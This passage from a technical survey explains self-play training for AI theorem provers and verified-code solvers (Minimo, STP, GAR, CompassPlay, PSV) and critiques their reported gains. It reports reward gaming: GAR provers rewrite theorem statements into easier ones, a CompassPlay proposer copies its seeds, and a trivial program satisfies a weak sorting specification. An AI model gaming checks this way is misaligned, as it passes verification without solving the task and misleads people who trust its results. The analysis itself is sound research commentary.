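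Ren and colleagues turn each step into two training problems. One keeps only the theorem's original assumptions, and the other adds the earlier steps as further assumptions. The two can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, if the outline above had also left its last line unproved, the version of that step with `h1` and `h2` as assumptions would have a one-line proof, while the version without them would be identical to the target.

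These problems joined the pool for expert iteration, in which the prover kept attempting whatever it hadn't yet solved. Ren and colleagues also selected hard problems that the small model couldn't prove whole, though it had proved every step. They paired each assembled proof with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about the plan, and used a few hundred of these examples to prepare a model with 671 billion parameters for reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each round of GRPO used 256 problems with 32 attempts per problem, for a total of 8,192 attempts of up to 32,768 tokens each.

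The paired examples show the model how to choose the steps, which the separate steps can't do. A model can become good at proving `h1` and `h2` and still never use a²b² + b²c² + c²a² as an intermediate expression. Ren and colleagues found that the model's proofs often departed from its own plan, so early in reinforcement learning they penalized proofs that left out the planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps.

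The finished model proved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts per problem, and 88.9% with 8,192. It also solved 49 of 658 Putnam problems. The steps used for training came from a separate half of miniF2F, so the test measured whether practice on steps from some problems helped with others. The scores don't isolate that effect, because Ren and colleagues also added newly translated problems to the pool, and the large model already had abilities of its own. An experiment could isolate it by training the same model for the same number of attempts without the subgoal problems.

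*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) also generates training problems of increasing difficulty, a method it calls scaffolded data synthesis. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), which describes a system built on these provers, reports that the version with 8 billion parameters solved 84.6% of miniF2F problems with 32 attempts at each, more than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has about 80 times as many parameters. A version with 32 billion parameters solved 88.1%, or 90.4% when it could revise its proofs after seeing Lean's error messages. But the Goedel team also trained the models to revise proofs this way and averaged several models to preserve variety, so we can't tell from these scores how much the generated problems contributed either.

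### Rewarding the proposer for the prover's progress

Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 received no feedback on whether the problems they wrote helped. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trains the proposer on that feedback. Its system, SOAR, starts with two copies of the same pretrained model, a teacher that proposes problems and a student that tries to solve them. The student trains on the teacher's problems and then attempts some of the hard target problems. The teacher's reward is the improvement in the student's success rate on those targets.

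This way of rewarding a teacher predates its use with language models. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) trained a teacher to choose sub-tasks for a student in simulated control problems, and rewarded it based on the student's relative improvement. SOAR's teacher also has to write the problems.

Suppose SOAR's teacher proposes two sets of problems for the quartic inequality. One contains special cases with c = 0, such as a⁴ + b⁴ ≥ 0, and the other contains instances of the lemma x² + y² + z² ≥ xy + yz + zx. The student soon solves both sets. After training on the special cases, it still fails all 100 attempts at the target, so the teacher gets a reward of 0. After training on the instances of the lemma, it succeeds three times in 100, so the teacher gets a reward of 0.03. This makes the teacher more likely to propose such problems, without anyone having to specify that the proof uses the lemma.

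This method takes a lot of compute because every reward requires training a student. If the teacher compares four sets of problems per update, and testing each set takes ten student updates, then 100 teacher updates require 4,000 student updates, plus the attempts at the targets. The reward is also noisy when progress is small. Suppose a set of problems raises the student's success rate from zero to 0.002 on each of 20 targets. With 32 attempts per target, there is a 28% chance that the student solves none of them and the teacher gets no reward for a useful set.

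Sundaram and colleagues tested SOAR on mathematics benchmark problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They report that the teacher's problems let the student start learning on these targets, even though the teacher was a copy of a model that couldn't solve them. The ability to write useful intermediate problems therefore seems partly separate from the ability to solve the final one.

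Their main comparison replaces the reward for measured progress with the kind used in earlier self-play systems, which does not depend on the targets. Rewarding measured progress worked better and avoided the instability and loss of variety that the earlier rewards often caused. This comparison isolates the effect of the reward more directly than the benchmark scores of AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 isolate the effect of their generated problems.

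Sundaram and colleagues also found that the structure and clarity of a generated question mattered more than the correctness of its answer. This is surprising, because a wrong reference answer rewards the student for being wrong. Perhaps the student still practises useful steps on the way to that answer. The finding may not apply to formal proofs, where the checker never rewards a wrong proof.

### Testing whether the easier problems helped

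Success on the easier problems isn't evidence of success on the target. In the puzzle experiment, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 for both mixtures that failed, because the model had mastered the easier half of the problems and learned nothing about the other half. A trainer who saw only the average might have concluded that training was going well.

The most direct evidence would be a target whose success rate rises from zero after the model trains only on related problems. Such evidence comes from one of the helpers that Prakash and Buvanesh built for Rewarding Progress. They trained this helper only on puzzles with five paths of five points, but it solved about 65% of puzzles with ten paths of ten points, so the skill must have carried over. Training on an equal mixture of both sizes raised the success rate on the larger puzzles to about 85%.

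A rise in success rate from zero can be misleading if the first measurement was unlucky. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 128 attempts in a row about 28% of the time. An experiment that selects problems because the model failed them must therefore give the untrained model a fresh set of attempts and compare the trained model with that result.

The model may also have improved from practising any mathematics at all. To test for this, a second copy of the model could train for the same number of attempts on unrelated problems that it solves equally often. If both copies improve by the same amount on the target, it didn't matter that the first copy's practice problems were related to the target. A similar test for AlphaProof would train the model for each target on variants of a different target.

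With formal proofs, a researcher can also look for the practised idea in the proof of the target. A proof of the quartic inequality might state the simpler one as a lemma and use it twice. If the model had just practised that lemma, this would be good evidence that the practice helped. But Lean's automatic tactics can hide the connection. Given six suitable squares, such as (a² − b²)² and (ab − bc)², a single tactic can finish the proof without mentioning the lemma. The squares follow the same pattern as the three that prove the simpler inequality, but a program that searched for the lemma's statement would miss the connection.

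## Training a proposer of theorems together with the prover

SOAR has to train a student every time it rewards its teacher. Rewarding a proposer based on the prover's success rate on the proposed theorem takes less compute, since the prover attempts the theorem anyway. As the prover improves, the proposer has to write harder theorems to earn the same reward, so in principle it can keep supplying useful problems throughout training. But Bailey and colleagues report that such systems tend to stop improving in long runs.

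### The loop and its usual reward

In each round, the proposer writes new theorems, usually after reading some existing ones. The prover attempts each theorem several times, and the checker accepts or rejects each attempt. The trainer then updates the prover on the accepted proofs and the proposer on the theorems that turned out to be of suitable difficulty. The proposer and prover can be the same model or separate models.

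Bailey and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2017 and 2018 in which one agent set goals for another in navigation and control tasks, and before that to programs that learned games by playing against themselves. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that mathematics differs from a board game. The rules of Go fix the starting position and determine who wins, while the rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct but not which theorem is worth proving. The proposer has to choose the theorem, and the trainer has to decide how to reward the proposer.

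*CompassPlay* (2026) describes the most common reward. If the checker accepts a share s of the prover's k attempts, the proposer earns

1 − s if s is above 0, and nothing if s is 0.

Without the second condition, the proposer would earn the most from theorems that nobody can prove. For a theorem with a true success rate of p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^k.

The first term is the proposer's average reward if unproved theorems counted too, and the second subtracts the cases in which all k attempts fail. With 16 attempts, the average reward is 0.14 at p = 0.01, peaks at 0.78 near p = 0.17, and falls to 0.5 at p = 0.5. The peak is near p = 0.26 with 8 attempts and near p = 0.11 with 32. A group of attempts is most likely to contain both successes and failures at p = 0.5, so this reward pushes the proposer towards theorems somewhat harder than those most useful to the prover right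 now. This may be an advantage if the prover is improving quickly.

### Minimo: starting from axioms

Minimo, Poesia and colleagues' system, starts with no mathematical knowledge except a list of axioms. Its model is a small transformer with about 8.45 million parameters, initialized at random. The same model proposes theorems and guides the search for their proofs.

A model with random parameters writes gibberish, so Minimo restricts it to well-formed statements. Minimo uses Peano, a simple formal language in which every expression has a type, such as "number" or "proposition". After each piece of text the model writes, a program called a completion engine finds the continuations that could still lead to a valid proposition, and the model has to choose among them.

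In arithmetic, for example, Peano has a number `z` for zero, a function `s` that adds one, the operations `+` and `*`, and an equality sign that turns two objects of the same type into a proposition. To write 2 + 1 = 0, the model produces

`(= (+ (s (s z)) (s z)) z)`

The model can't start a statement with `z`, because a number isn't a proposition. After `(= (+`, it needs a number, so it can write `z` or begin an expression with `s`, `+` or `*`, but not another equality sign. It chooses among the permitted options using its own probabilities. The method can produce every valid statement and no invalid ones, though Minimo gives up on a statement that is still unfinished after 150 tokens, which happens less than 10% of the time.

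A well-formed statement can still be false, as 2 + 1 = 0 is. Minimo looks for a proof with a tree search over sequences of proof steps, in which the model estimates which steps and positions are promising. Peano provides a finite list of legal steps at each point, so the model only has to rank them. Each search can expand the tree up to 1,000 times.

### Measuring difficulty by the likelihood of the proof

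Instead of counting successful attempts, Minimo measures difficulty by how likely the current model was to choose the steps of the proof:

log P(proof) = log P(step 1) + log P(step 2) + … + log P(last step).

If the model gave the three steps of a proof probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole proof has a probability of 0.01 and a log-likelihood of about −4.6. Poesia and colleagues show that the search usually finds proofs with a higher log-likelihood sooner. Computing the log-likelihood requires only one proof, whereas estimating a success rate requires many attempts.

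It also makes long proofs look hard. Ten fairly obvious steps with a probability of 0.6 each multiply to about 0.006, so they count as harder than two surprising steps with a probability of 0.1 each, which multiply to 0.01.

After each round, Minimo ranks the statements it has proved by this measure. It labels the 10% with the least likely proofs "hard", the 50% with the most likely proofs "trivial", and the rest "easy". It then trains the model to write each statement when given its label, and in the next round prompts it for hard ones. Since the labels depend on the current model and the latest batch, the standard for "hard" rises as the prover improves.

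### Learning from failed searches

In the first round, Minimo proves only about 10–20% of its 200 conjectures. The others are false or too hard, and their searches end without a proof. *Hindsight relabeling*, a technique from reinforcement learning, makes use of these failed searches by treating whatever an attempt did achieve as its goal.

Suppose Minimo tries to prove that 2 + 1 = 0. The axiom n + s(m) = s(n + m) gives 2 + 1 = s(2 + 0), and the axiom n + 0 = n reduces this to s(2), which is 3. The search never proves 2 + 1 = 0, but it has proved 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo extracts these steps from the search tree, removes any that the new conclusion doesn't need, and saves the result as a proof of 2 + 1 = 3. This resembles AlphaGeometry's tracing back, except that it starts from failed conjectures instead of random diagrams.

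Minimo keeps a relabeled statement only if it is new, because otherwise facts like 0 = 0 would fill the training data. A single search can still yield hundreds of new true statements. The prover learns from them which steps lead to proofs, and the proposer gets examples of true statements with known difficulty.

Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures each in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, with three random seeds per domain. A group is a set with an operation that has an identity and inverses, like addition on the integers. (Their axioms also make the operation commutative.) In all three domains, the proofs of the system's own conjectures got longer:

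| Domain | Average proof, first round | Average proof, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 steps | 5 steps | 4 steps | 9 steps |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 steps | 4.21 steps | 5 steps | 11 steps |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 steps | 3.35 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |

Without relabeling, the proposed conjectures became easy in every domain. In arithmetic, the share that Minimo proved rose sharply, but most were trivial statements with unnecessary assumptions added, and the most common conclusion was 0 = 0. With relabeling, the share proved in arithmetic stayed level for a while and then fell, even though the prover was improving. A high share of proved conjectures is therefore poor evidence that the training loop is working.

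A better test is whether the prover gets better at proving theorems that people chose. Poesia and colleagues used theorems from Stephen Kleene's logic textbook and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to write formal proofs. Minimo solved more of both as it trained, although it never trained on them. In arithmetic, only the final model proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m and not on n. Its proof takes 12 steps in the main case, compared with 7 in a human-written proof. This is good evidence that practice on invented theorems helps a model prove theorems that people chose, though only short ones that follow directly from the axioms.

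Minimo never adds the theorems it proves to the facts it can use. Every proof therefore starts from the axioms, and the easiest way to make a conjecture harder is to make it longer. The group-theory conjecture with the longest proof in the last round states that if e = (g⁻¹)², where e is the identity, then e² = e(e(e(g⁻¹)²)). Its proof takes nine steps, mostly because the statement repeatedly multiplies by the identity.

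### STP: starting from a pretrained model

Dong and Ma designed STP for Lean and Isabelle, which have large libraries and no finite list of possible steps. Minimo forces every proposal to be valid, but STP can't do this in Lean or Isabelle, so it relies on a pretrained language model to write valid statements.

The model first learns to propose theorems from examples in Lean's library. Dong and Ma built each example from a lemma and two later theorems in the same file whose proofs both use it. Given the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, the model learns to write the second theorem. Since people tend to put related results in the same file, this teaches the model what a natural next theorem looks like.

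In self-play, the first theorem is a *seed*, a Lean Workbook statement that the model has already proved. The prompt contains the seed, its proof and a lemma from that proof. Sometimes the lemma is the trivial statement `True`, which lets the model propose something in another direction. Some lemmas, such as the fact that squares are never negative, appear in many proofs, so Dong and Ma limit each lemma to at most a tenth of the prompts.

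Here is a seed and the conjecture that the model produced from it in the last round, lightly tidied:

```
theorem seed (x : Real) (h0 : 0 ≤ x) (h1 : x ≤ 1) :
    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2

theorem conjecture (x : Real) (h0 : 0 ≤ x) (h1 : x ≤ 1)
    (n : Nat) (hn : 1 ≤ n) : 1 + x^n ≤ (1 + x)^(2*n)
```

The seed is true because (1 + x)² is 1 + 2x + x², and 2x isn't negative. The same method proves the conjecture. Expanding (1 + x)^n gives 1, x^n and other terms that aren't negative, so (1 + x)^n is at least 1 + x^n, and (1 + x)^(2n) is at least as large as (1 + x)^n. The conjecture also generalizes the seed. For n = 1, it says that 1 + x ≤ (1 + x)², which implies the seed because x² is at most x when x is between 0 and 1.

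Another of Dong and Ma's hand-picked examples is less elegant. From the fact that n − 1 divides n^k − 1, the model produced the conjecture that dividing x^n − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0. As they acknowledge, people would be unlikely to put this conjecture in a collection of problems, though it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

In each round, the prover makes 32 attempts at every conjecture and at every Lean Workbook statement it hasn't yet proved. The number of conjectures never exceeds the number of unproved statements, so the conjectures take up at most half the attempts.

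### Choosing which conjectures to learn from

STP trains its proposer by imitation. After each round, it selects some of the conjectures and trains the model to produce more like them. Dong and Ma say the main technical difficulty was deciding which to select.

STP first keeps the conjectures for which 32 attempts yield between one and eight accepted proofs, a success rate above 0 and at most 1/4. A conjecture with a true success rate of 0.1 passes about 96% of the time, one at 0.01 about 27%, and one at 0.5 less than 1%. The filter therefore removes almost all easy conjectures, but it fairly often keeps a very hard one because the prover got lucky.

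An accepted proof of the conjecture must also use the lemma from the prompt. This discourages the model from ignoring the prompt and writing the same kind of theorem every time.

An *elegance filter* then removes contrived conjectures, on the idea that a complicated statement with a short proof probably isn't interesting. It divides the length of each conjecture's shortest accepted proof by the length of the conjecture, and drops the fifth with the lowest ratios. A 400-character conjecture with a 100-character proof has a ratio of 0.25, while an 80-character conjecture with a 240-character proof has a ratio of 3. Dong and Ma give an example of a contrived conjecture, about positive numbers a, b and c with a + b + c = 1. Part of it says that three fractions add up to at least 3/4, but each fraction is 1 divided by the square of a + b + c, so each equals 1 and the sum is 3. The filter only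 ranks conjectures against one another, so if they all became contrived, it would still keep four fifths of them.

Finally, STP reweights the remaining conjectures. In early experiments, the model proposed mostly algebra conjectures, even when the seed was about number theory. To counter this, STP matches each unproved Lean Workbook statement to the most similar conjecture, measuring similarity with the model's internal representations of the two. A conjecture's weight is proportional to the number of statements matched to it.

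Suppose STP has kept two conjectures about inequalities and one about divisibility, and three statements of each kind remain unproved. If all three inequality statements are closest to the first inequality conjecture, that conjecture gets a weight of 1.5, the other inequality conjecture gets 0 and the divisibility conjecture gets 1.5. Inequalities then make up half the proposer's training instead of two thirds. These weights bring the distribution of conjectures as close as possible to that of the unproved statements. To keep training stable, STP stops matching statements to a conjecture once its weight exceeds 3.

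Many of the unproved statements are false, so false statements strongly influence the weights. This may do little harm if they still lead the model towards true statements on the same topic, such as divisibility.

### Keeping the prover's earlier skills

STP trains its prover on accepted proofs from the last three rounds, leaving out proofs of statements with a success rate of 1/2 or more. Each statement counts about equally, however many proofs it has. Shorter proofs and proofs that Lean checks quickly get more weight. Before Dong and Ma added the preference for quick checking, Lean took twice as long to check the proofs as the model took to write them.

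A model trained only on recent proofs can forget what it learned earlier. STP therefore periodically discards the current model and retrains the original one on the library proofs and the accepted proofs from all previous rounds, with at most 16 proofs per statement. It includes only statements that were hard for the prover at the time, with a success rate of 1/4 or less. STP repeats this retraining at the end to produce the final prover. Polu and colleagues also restarted from the same base model, but in every round.

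### Results of STP

The Lean run lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. STP proved 28.5% of Lean Workbook, more than twice the 13.2% that an earlier project reached with expert iteration. That project used a different model and a different proof search method, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to how STP supplied problems.

Dong and Ma made a fairer comparison by running expert iteration themselves from the same starting model, with about the same number of attempts per round. STP's cumulative solve rate grew considerably faster. In Isabelle, they also continued from two checkpoints of the STP run with either expert iteration or sampling alone. Continuing with STP did better in both cases.

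In the Isabelle run, 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements produced 131 proofs, which cover at most 131 of the roughly 79,000 statements, or about 0.17%. The model proved at least 47% of its own conjectures. So by then expert iteration had almost nothing new to learn from, while STP had thousands of new theorems with proofs.

To test whether the conjectures helped on problems from other sources, Dong and Ma retrained the final prover without the proofs of conjectures. With 128 attempts per problem, its score fell from 61.2% to 58.3% on miniF2F and from 19.5% to 17.4% on ProofNet, so the conjectures did help. Dong and Ma didn't test STP with a proposer that never learned, or with any one of the filters removed, so we can't tell which parts of the design mattered.

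With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP solved 65.0% of miniF2F, 23.9% of ProofNet and 8 of 644 Putnam problems. In early 2025, these were the best results for models that write a whole proof at once, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 scored much higher on miniF2F later that year.

### GAR: combining two problems into a harder one

*GAR* (Wang, Yao et al., 2025) uses two separate models with opposing goals. The prover gets a higher reward when it succeeds. The proposer, which the paper calls a fuser, gets a higher reward the more often the prover fails, as long as the prover succeeds at least once.

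The fuser is Qwen3-8B, a general language model. It reads two problems in ordinary language, drawn from a collection of 793,243, and writes a harder problem that combines their main ideas. For example, one problem might be to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and the other to prove that n² + n is always even. A combined problem could be to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers, plus n, is always even. Solving it requires both ideas, and the statement doesn't mention n².

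A second model translates the new problem into Lean, and the prover makes 16 attempts at it. Wang and colleagues combine the problems in ordinary language because models of this size know little Lean and often write formal statements that don't compile. But translation brings back the risk of unfaithful statements, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the translation is faithful.

The fuser's reward is

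(1 − p)·(1 − m) if p is above 0, and 0 otherwise,

where p is the share of attempts that Lean accepts and m is the share in which the prover changes the statement. If Lean accepts 4 of the 16 attempts and the prover changes the statement in 2, the reward is 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66.

The factor involving m is there because GAR lets the prover rewrite the theorem along with the proof, so the prover can replace a hard theorem with an easy one. Wang and colleagues still allowed rewriting because they thought a ban would suppress the useful self-correction that modern provers often do while reasoning. The prover therefore receives 1 for an accepted proof and presumably 0.5 if it changed the statement, though the published formula doesn't mention correctness. When they removed both penalties, the share of theorems that the prover changed at least once rose from 43% to 74% in four steps. With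 the penalties, it stayed below 40%.

The penalties limited how often the provers changed theorem statements, but the changes still became more common. On miniF2F, a DeepSeek prover changed 7% of the theorems at least once before GAR training and 13% afterwards. For a Goedel prover, the share rose from 24% to 27%. Wang and colleagues count proofs of changed statements as wrong when they test the prover, so the changes don't inflate the benchmark scores.

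The generated problems became harder. In each round, Wang and colleagues took 50 new problems and measured how often the original Goedel prover and the trained one solved them. The original prover's success rate fell from 29% to 8% over five rounds. The trained prover's rate fell at first, then stayed at about 20–22%, so it was improving roughly as fast as the problems got harder.

### How much GAR improved the provers

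GAR training raised the scores of both provers. With 32 attempts per problem, the results were:

| Prover | Benchmark | Before | After | Additional problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | miniF2F | 70.49% | 74.18% | 9 of 244 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8B) | miniF2F | 77.87% | 80.33% | 6 of 244 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | ProofNet | 22.58% | 25.81% | 6 of 186 |

The 4.20% average gain that Wang and colleagues report on miniF2F is relative to the starting scores and amounts to about 3.1 percentage points. They also say that GAR solved four more Putnam problems, but their table shows an increase of two, from 22 to 24 out of 660.

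They limited every answer to 16,384 tokens, and both provers do better when allowed longer answers. With a higher limit, the untrained Goedel prover has scored 84.6%, more than the GAR-trained version scored under this one. Part of GAR's gain may therefore come from teaching the provers to finish within the limit. But three rounds of ordinary GRPO on existing problems, with the same number of attempts, left the Goedel prover slightly worse, at 77.46%, so the generated problems do seem to have helped in some way.

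Training the fuser also seems to have mattered. With a frozen fuser, the Goedel prover ended where it had started, at 77.87%. Bailey and colleagues likewise found that freezing the proposer limited the prover's progress, because the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, though, the prover solved only six more problems with the trained fuser than with the frozen one, and each was tested in a single training run, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

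The ProofNet gain is doubtful for another reason. Wang and colleagues print two theorems that the trained prover solved and the original didn't, and neither is convincing. The first is about primitive roots modulo a prime p, which are numbers whose first power equal to 1 is the (p − 1)th. The Lean statement uses `IsPrimitiveRoot a p`, which means that the first such power is the pth. No number has that property, since a^p always equals a modulo p, so the theorem is only an equivalence between two claims that are always false.

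The second theorem is that a certain polynomial of degree 4 can't be factored. The printed proof is little more than `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a result that would finish the proof. If it doesn't find one, it leaves a gap, as `sorry` does. The library is unlikely to contain a theorem that settles this polynomial in one step, so this is probably not a proof. Wang and colleagues rejected proofs that relied on `sorry` or its synonym `admit`, but a filter that searched only for those words would have missed `apply?`. The whole gain is six theorems, so a few cases like these could account for much of it.

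GAR was also a very small experiment. It generated 1,024 problems per round for three to five rounds, so each prover made at most about 82,000 attempts, compared with STP's 241 million. At this scale, it needed only about 140 hours on an H100 graphics processor per prover, but it provides little evidence about how the loop behaves over long runs.

### The three rewards compared

The systems differ in how they measure difficulty and in what they do with a conjecture that the prover can't prove.

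| | Minimo | STP | GAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Likelihood of the proof under the current model | Success rate in 32 attempts | Success rate in 16 attempts |
| What the proposer learns to write | Statements like the hardest 10% of those proved | Conjectures with a success rate above 0 and at most 1/4 | Problems with the lowest success rate above 0 |
| Other conditions | Relabeled statements must be new | Proof uses the lemma, elegance filter, weights based on unproved statements | Lower reward if the prover changes the statement |
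| Conjecture with no proof | Relabels the search as proofs of other statements | Leaves it out of training | Gives it a reward of 0 |
| Training method for the proposer | Imitation with difficulty labels | Weighted imitation | GRPO |

GAR compares the rewards of all 1,024 problems in a round, so a reward of 0 makes the fuser less likely to write similar problems. STP has no such penalty. Its proposer is trained only on conjectures that passed the filters, so bad proposals become rarer only because the model imitates good ones. GAR's penalty, however, also applies to true theorems that are too hard for the prover. If the prover has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, all 16 attempts fail about 85% of the time, and the fuser then receives the same reward as it would for a false theorem.

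Only STP takes account of the problems people want solved, and it does so only through the weights. GAR's fuser starts from human-written problems, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the new problem is related to them. Minimo has no target problems.

### Rewarding conjectures by their effect on the prover

Two conjectures with the same success rate can differ greatly in what they teach. SOAR measures the difference by training a student, whereas *CompassPlay* estimates it from gradients. Suppose the prover took a small training step on the proof of a conjecture. Its loss on some reference proof, which measures how unlikely the model finds that proof, would fall by approximately

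η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩,

where η is the size of the step, g is the gradient of the loss on the conjecture's proof, g_ref is the gradient on the reference proof, and the brackets stand for the inner product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practising the conjecture should also help with the reference. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, so a large gradient earns nothing extra. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.

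The Lean experiment used the 3,323 hard problems that Bailey and colleagues selected. It had no outside reference proofs, so it used the prover's own proof of the seed. The seed was in the proposer's prompt, and the easiest way to match a proof's gradient is to propose the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the conjectures that qualified for a reward were near-copies of their seeds, often with only the names changed. Under the ordinary reward of 1 − s, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by round 40.

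To discourage copying, *CompassPlay* multiplies the cosine by

1 − (tokens that the conjecture and the seed share) / (distinct tokens in either).

If the two statements share 15 of 25 tokens, the factor is 0.4, and an exact copy earns nothing. With this change, the prover solved as many target problems as it had after 150 rounds with the ordinary reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each method was run only once, so the saving could partly be luck. The factor also measures only wording, so a proposer could still earn a high reward by restating the seed in different terms. And since the prover has already proved every seed, a high cosine means the conjecture exercises skills the prover already has, which may not be the ones it needs for the unsolved problems.

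## Proposing and solving verified programming problems

A proposer and a prover can also train on programs. The proposer writes a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program should do, and the prover writes the program. The specification's *preconditions* limit the inputs, and its *postconditions* state what must be true of the output. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition could be that the list isn't empty. The postconditions would be that the output is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

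The certificate is the program plus annotations that help a verifier prove it correct for every permitted input. A common annotation is a *loop invariant*, a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. In this example, the invariant could be that the largest number found so far is one of the numbers the loop has read, and that none of those is larger. Once the loop has read the whole list, the invariant implies both postconditions. Without the invariant, the verifier may reject a correct program.

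### The Propose, Solve, Verify loop

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop, PSV, for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. PSV starts with a pool of existing specifications but no human-written solutions. In each round, the solver, a three-billion-parameter model, attempts every specification in the pool ten times, and Verus checks the attempts. The trainer keeps at most one accepted program per specification and fine-tunes the original model on these programs. The proposer then adds new specifications to the pool.

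PSV labels each specification by how many of ten attempts are accepted: "easy" for eight or more, "medium" for two to seven, "hard" for one and "impossible" for none. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty, so PSV will label some solvable specifications impossible.

The proposer's weights never change. Its prompt contains twelve labeled specifications from the pool, three from each difficulty level (easy, medium, hard and impossible), and an instruction to write a new one at a given level. PSV requests equal numbers at all four levels. The average score over all the tests was 43.31% with this setup, 41.66% when only hard specifications were requested, and 40.87% when the labels were removed from the prompt. The proposer controls difficulty only loosely. The solver's average success rate was 0.55 on specifications requested as easy, 0.45 on medium ones and 0.36 on hard ones.

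Before the solver attempts new specifications, PSV removes duplicates and compiles each remaining one with a placeholder instead of a program. Of the distinct specifications, 47.7% compile. The solver could never solve the others, so skipping the compilation check wouldn't change what it learns, but would more than double the computation used on attempts.

Wilf and colleagues chose expert iteration over GRPO because Verus, though sound, rejects correct programs that it can't verify. GRPO would make those programs less probable, while expert iteration ignores them. This reason isn't entirely convincing, because a program that Verus can't verify isn't a usable certificate, and making it less probable may be what the trainer wants.

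### Results on three benchmarks

Wilf and colleagues used three sets of Verus problems. Dafny2Verus has 274 problems translated from Dafny. The other two have 78 problems from MBPP and 85 from HumanEval, both collections of Python exercises. The table gives *pass@1*, the share of single attempts that Verus accepts, averaged over the problems in each set. For the trained models, it is also averaged over five training runs.

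| Method | Starting specifications | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus (prompting with 50 examples) | None | 24.06% | 6.48% | 7.24% |
| Expert iteration | Dafny2Verus | 34.46% | 10.99% | 10.99% |
| PSV | Dafny2Verus | 65.63% | 25.25% | 16.18% |
| Expert iteration | The test set's own | 34.46% | 3.83% | 5.56% |
| PSV | The test set's own | 65.63% | 36.78% | 19.07% |

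PSV's headline gain of "up to 9.6x" compares its 36.78% on MBPP with 3.83% for an unusually weak baseline, expert iteration on MBPP's 78 specifications. That baseline did worse than AlphaVerus, which involves no training, and about a third as well as expert iteration on Dafny2Verus. When both methods started from Dafny2Verus, PSV's gain was 2.3x on MBPP and 1.5x on HumanEval. These gains are still large, though PSV also made many more attempts because it tried the generated specifications as well.

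When the starting specifications came from the test set itself, raising the number of problems generated per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased pass@1 on Dafny2Verus from 59.5% to 74.3%. On MBPP, going from 1,000 to 32,000 increased it from 22.3% to 44.3%. When the starting specifications came from Dafny2Verus, going from 4,000 to 32,000 raised MBPP from 21.8% to 32.0% but left HumanEval at about 14%. So a larger supply doesn't help much if the problems are too unlike the ones in the test.

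Spreading the same number of problems over more rounds helped even more. With 1,000 generated problems in total, pass@1 on Dafny2Verus was 21.0% after one round and 42.3% after five. Generating 4,000 problems in one round gave only 28.0%. However, the solver retries the whole pool in every round, so five rounds also involve more attempts than one.

### Training without the verifier

To test how much verification mattered, Wilf and colleagues trained a solver on all its generated programs, whether or not Verus accepted them. When training started from Dafny2Verus, pass@1 fell from 65.63% to 31.82% on Dafny2Verus, from 25.25% to 11.31% on MBPP and from 16.18% to 7.75% on HumanEval. Expert iteration, which verified its programs but used no generated problems, scored about the same as this unverified solver on the first two benchmarks and higher on HumanEval. The generated problems therefore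 helped little without a way to reject wrong solutions.

This experiment removed all checking of solutions, so it doesn't show how much better a formal verifier is than ordinary tests, which would also have rejected many of the wrong programs.

### Specifications that are too weak

The ICML 2026 summary of *Propose, Solve, Verify* suggests that AI could one day teach itself in any field where correctness can be mathematically checked. But a verifier checks a program only against the specification it receives. Suppose the proposer wants a sorting program and requires only that the output be in order:

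```
fn sort(s: Vec<i32>) -> (r: Vec<i32>)
    ensures forall|i: int, j: int|
        0 <= i < j < r.len() ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
    Vec::new()
}
```

The `ensures` clause is the postcondition, and the last part is the program, which ignores its input and returns an empty list. The program meets the specification because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. Wilf and colleagues' example of a sorting specification has the same gap, since they describe it as requiring only a sorted output.

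A specification for sorting can still be too weak after requirements are added. If the output must be in order and as long as the input, a program can return all zeros. If every output number must also come from the input, a program can turn 3, 2, 2, 1 into 1, 1, 1, 1. If every input number must also appear in the output, 1, 2, 3, 3 still passes. The specification has to require each number to occur equally often in both lists. A single ordinary test, that sorting 3, 2, 2, 1 gives 1, 2, 2, 3, would have caught all of these wrong programs, even though no finite set of tests can prove a sorting program correct.

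PSV has no check for weak specifications. It would label the weak specification above "easy" and train the solver on the empty list. The gains on MBPP and HumanEval show that the generated specifications were useful overall, but they don't show how many were weak.

### Contradictory and unimplementable specifications

Contradictory preconditions are the counterpart of a vacuous statement in mathematics. If n must be both below 0 and above 10, every program is acceptable, because no input meets the conditions. Contradictory postconditions make a problem unsolvable, since no program can return a number that is both larger and smaller than n.

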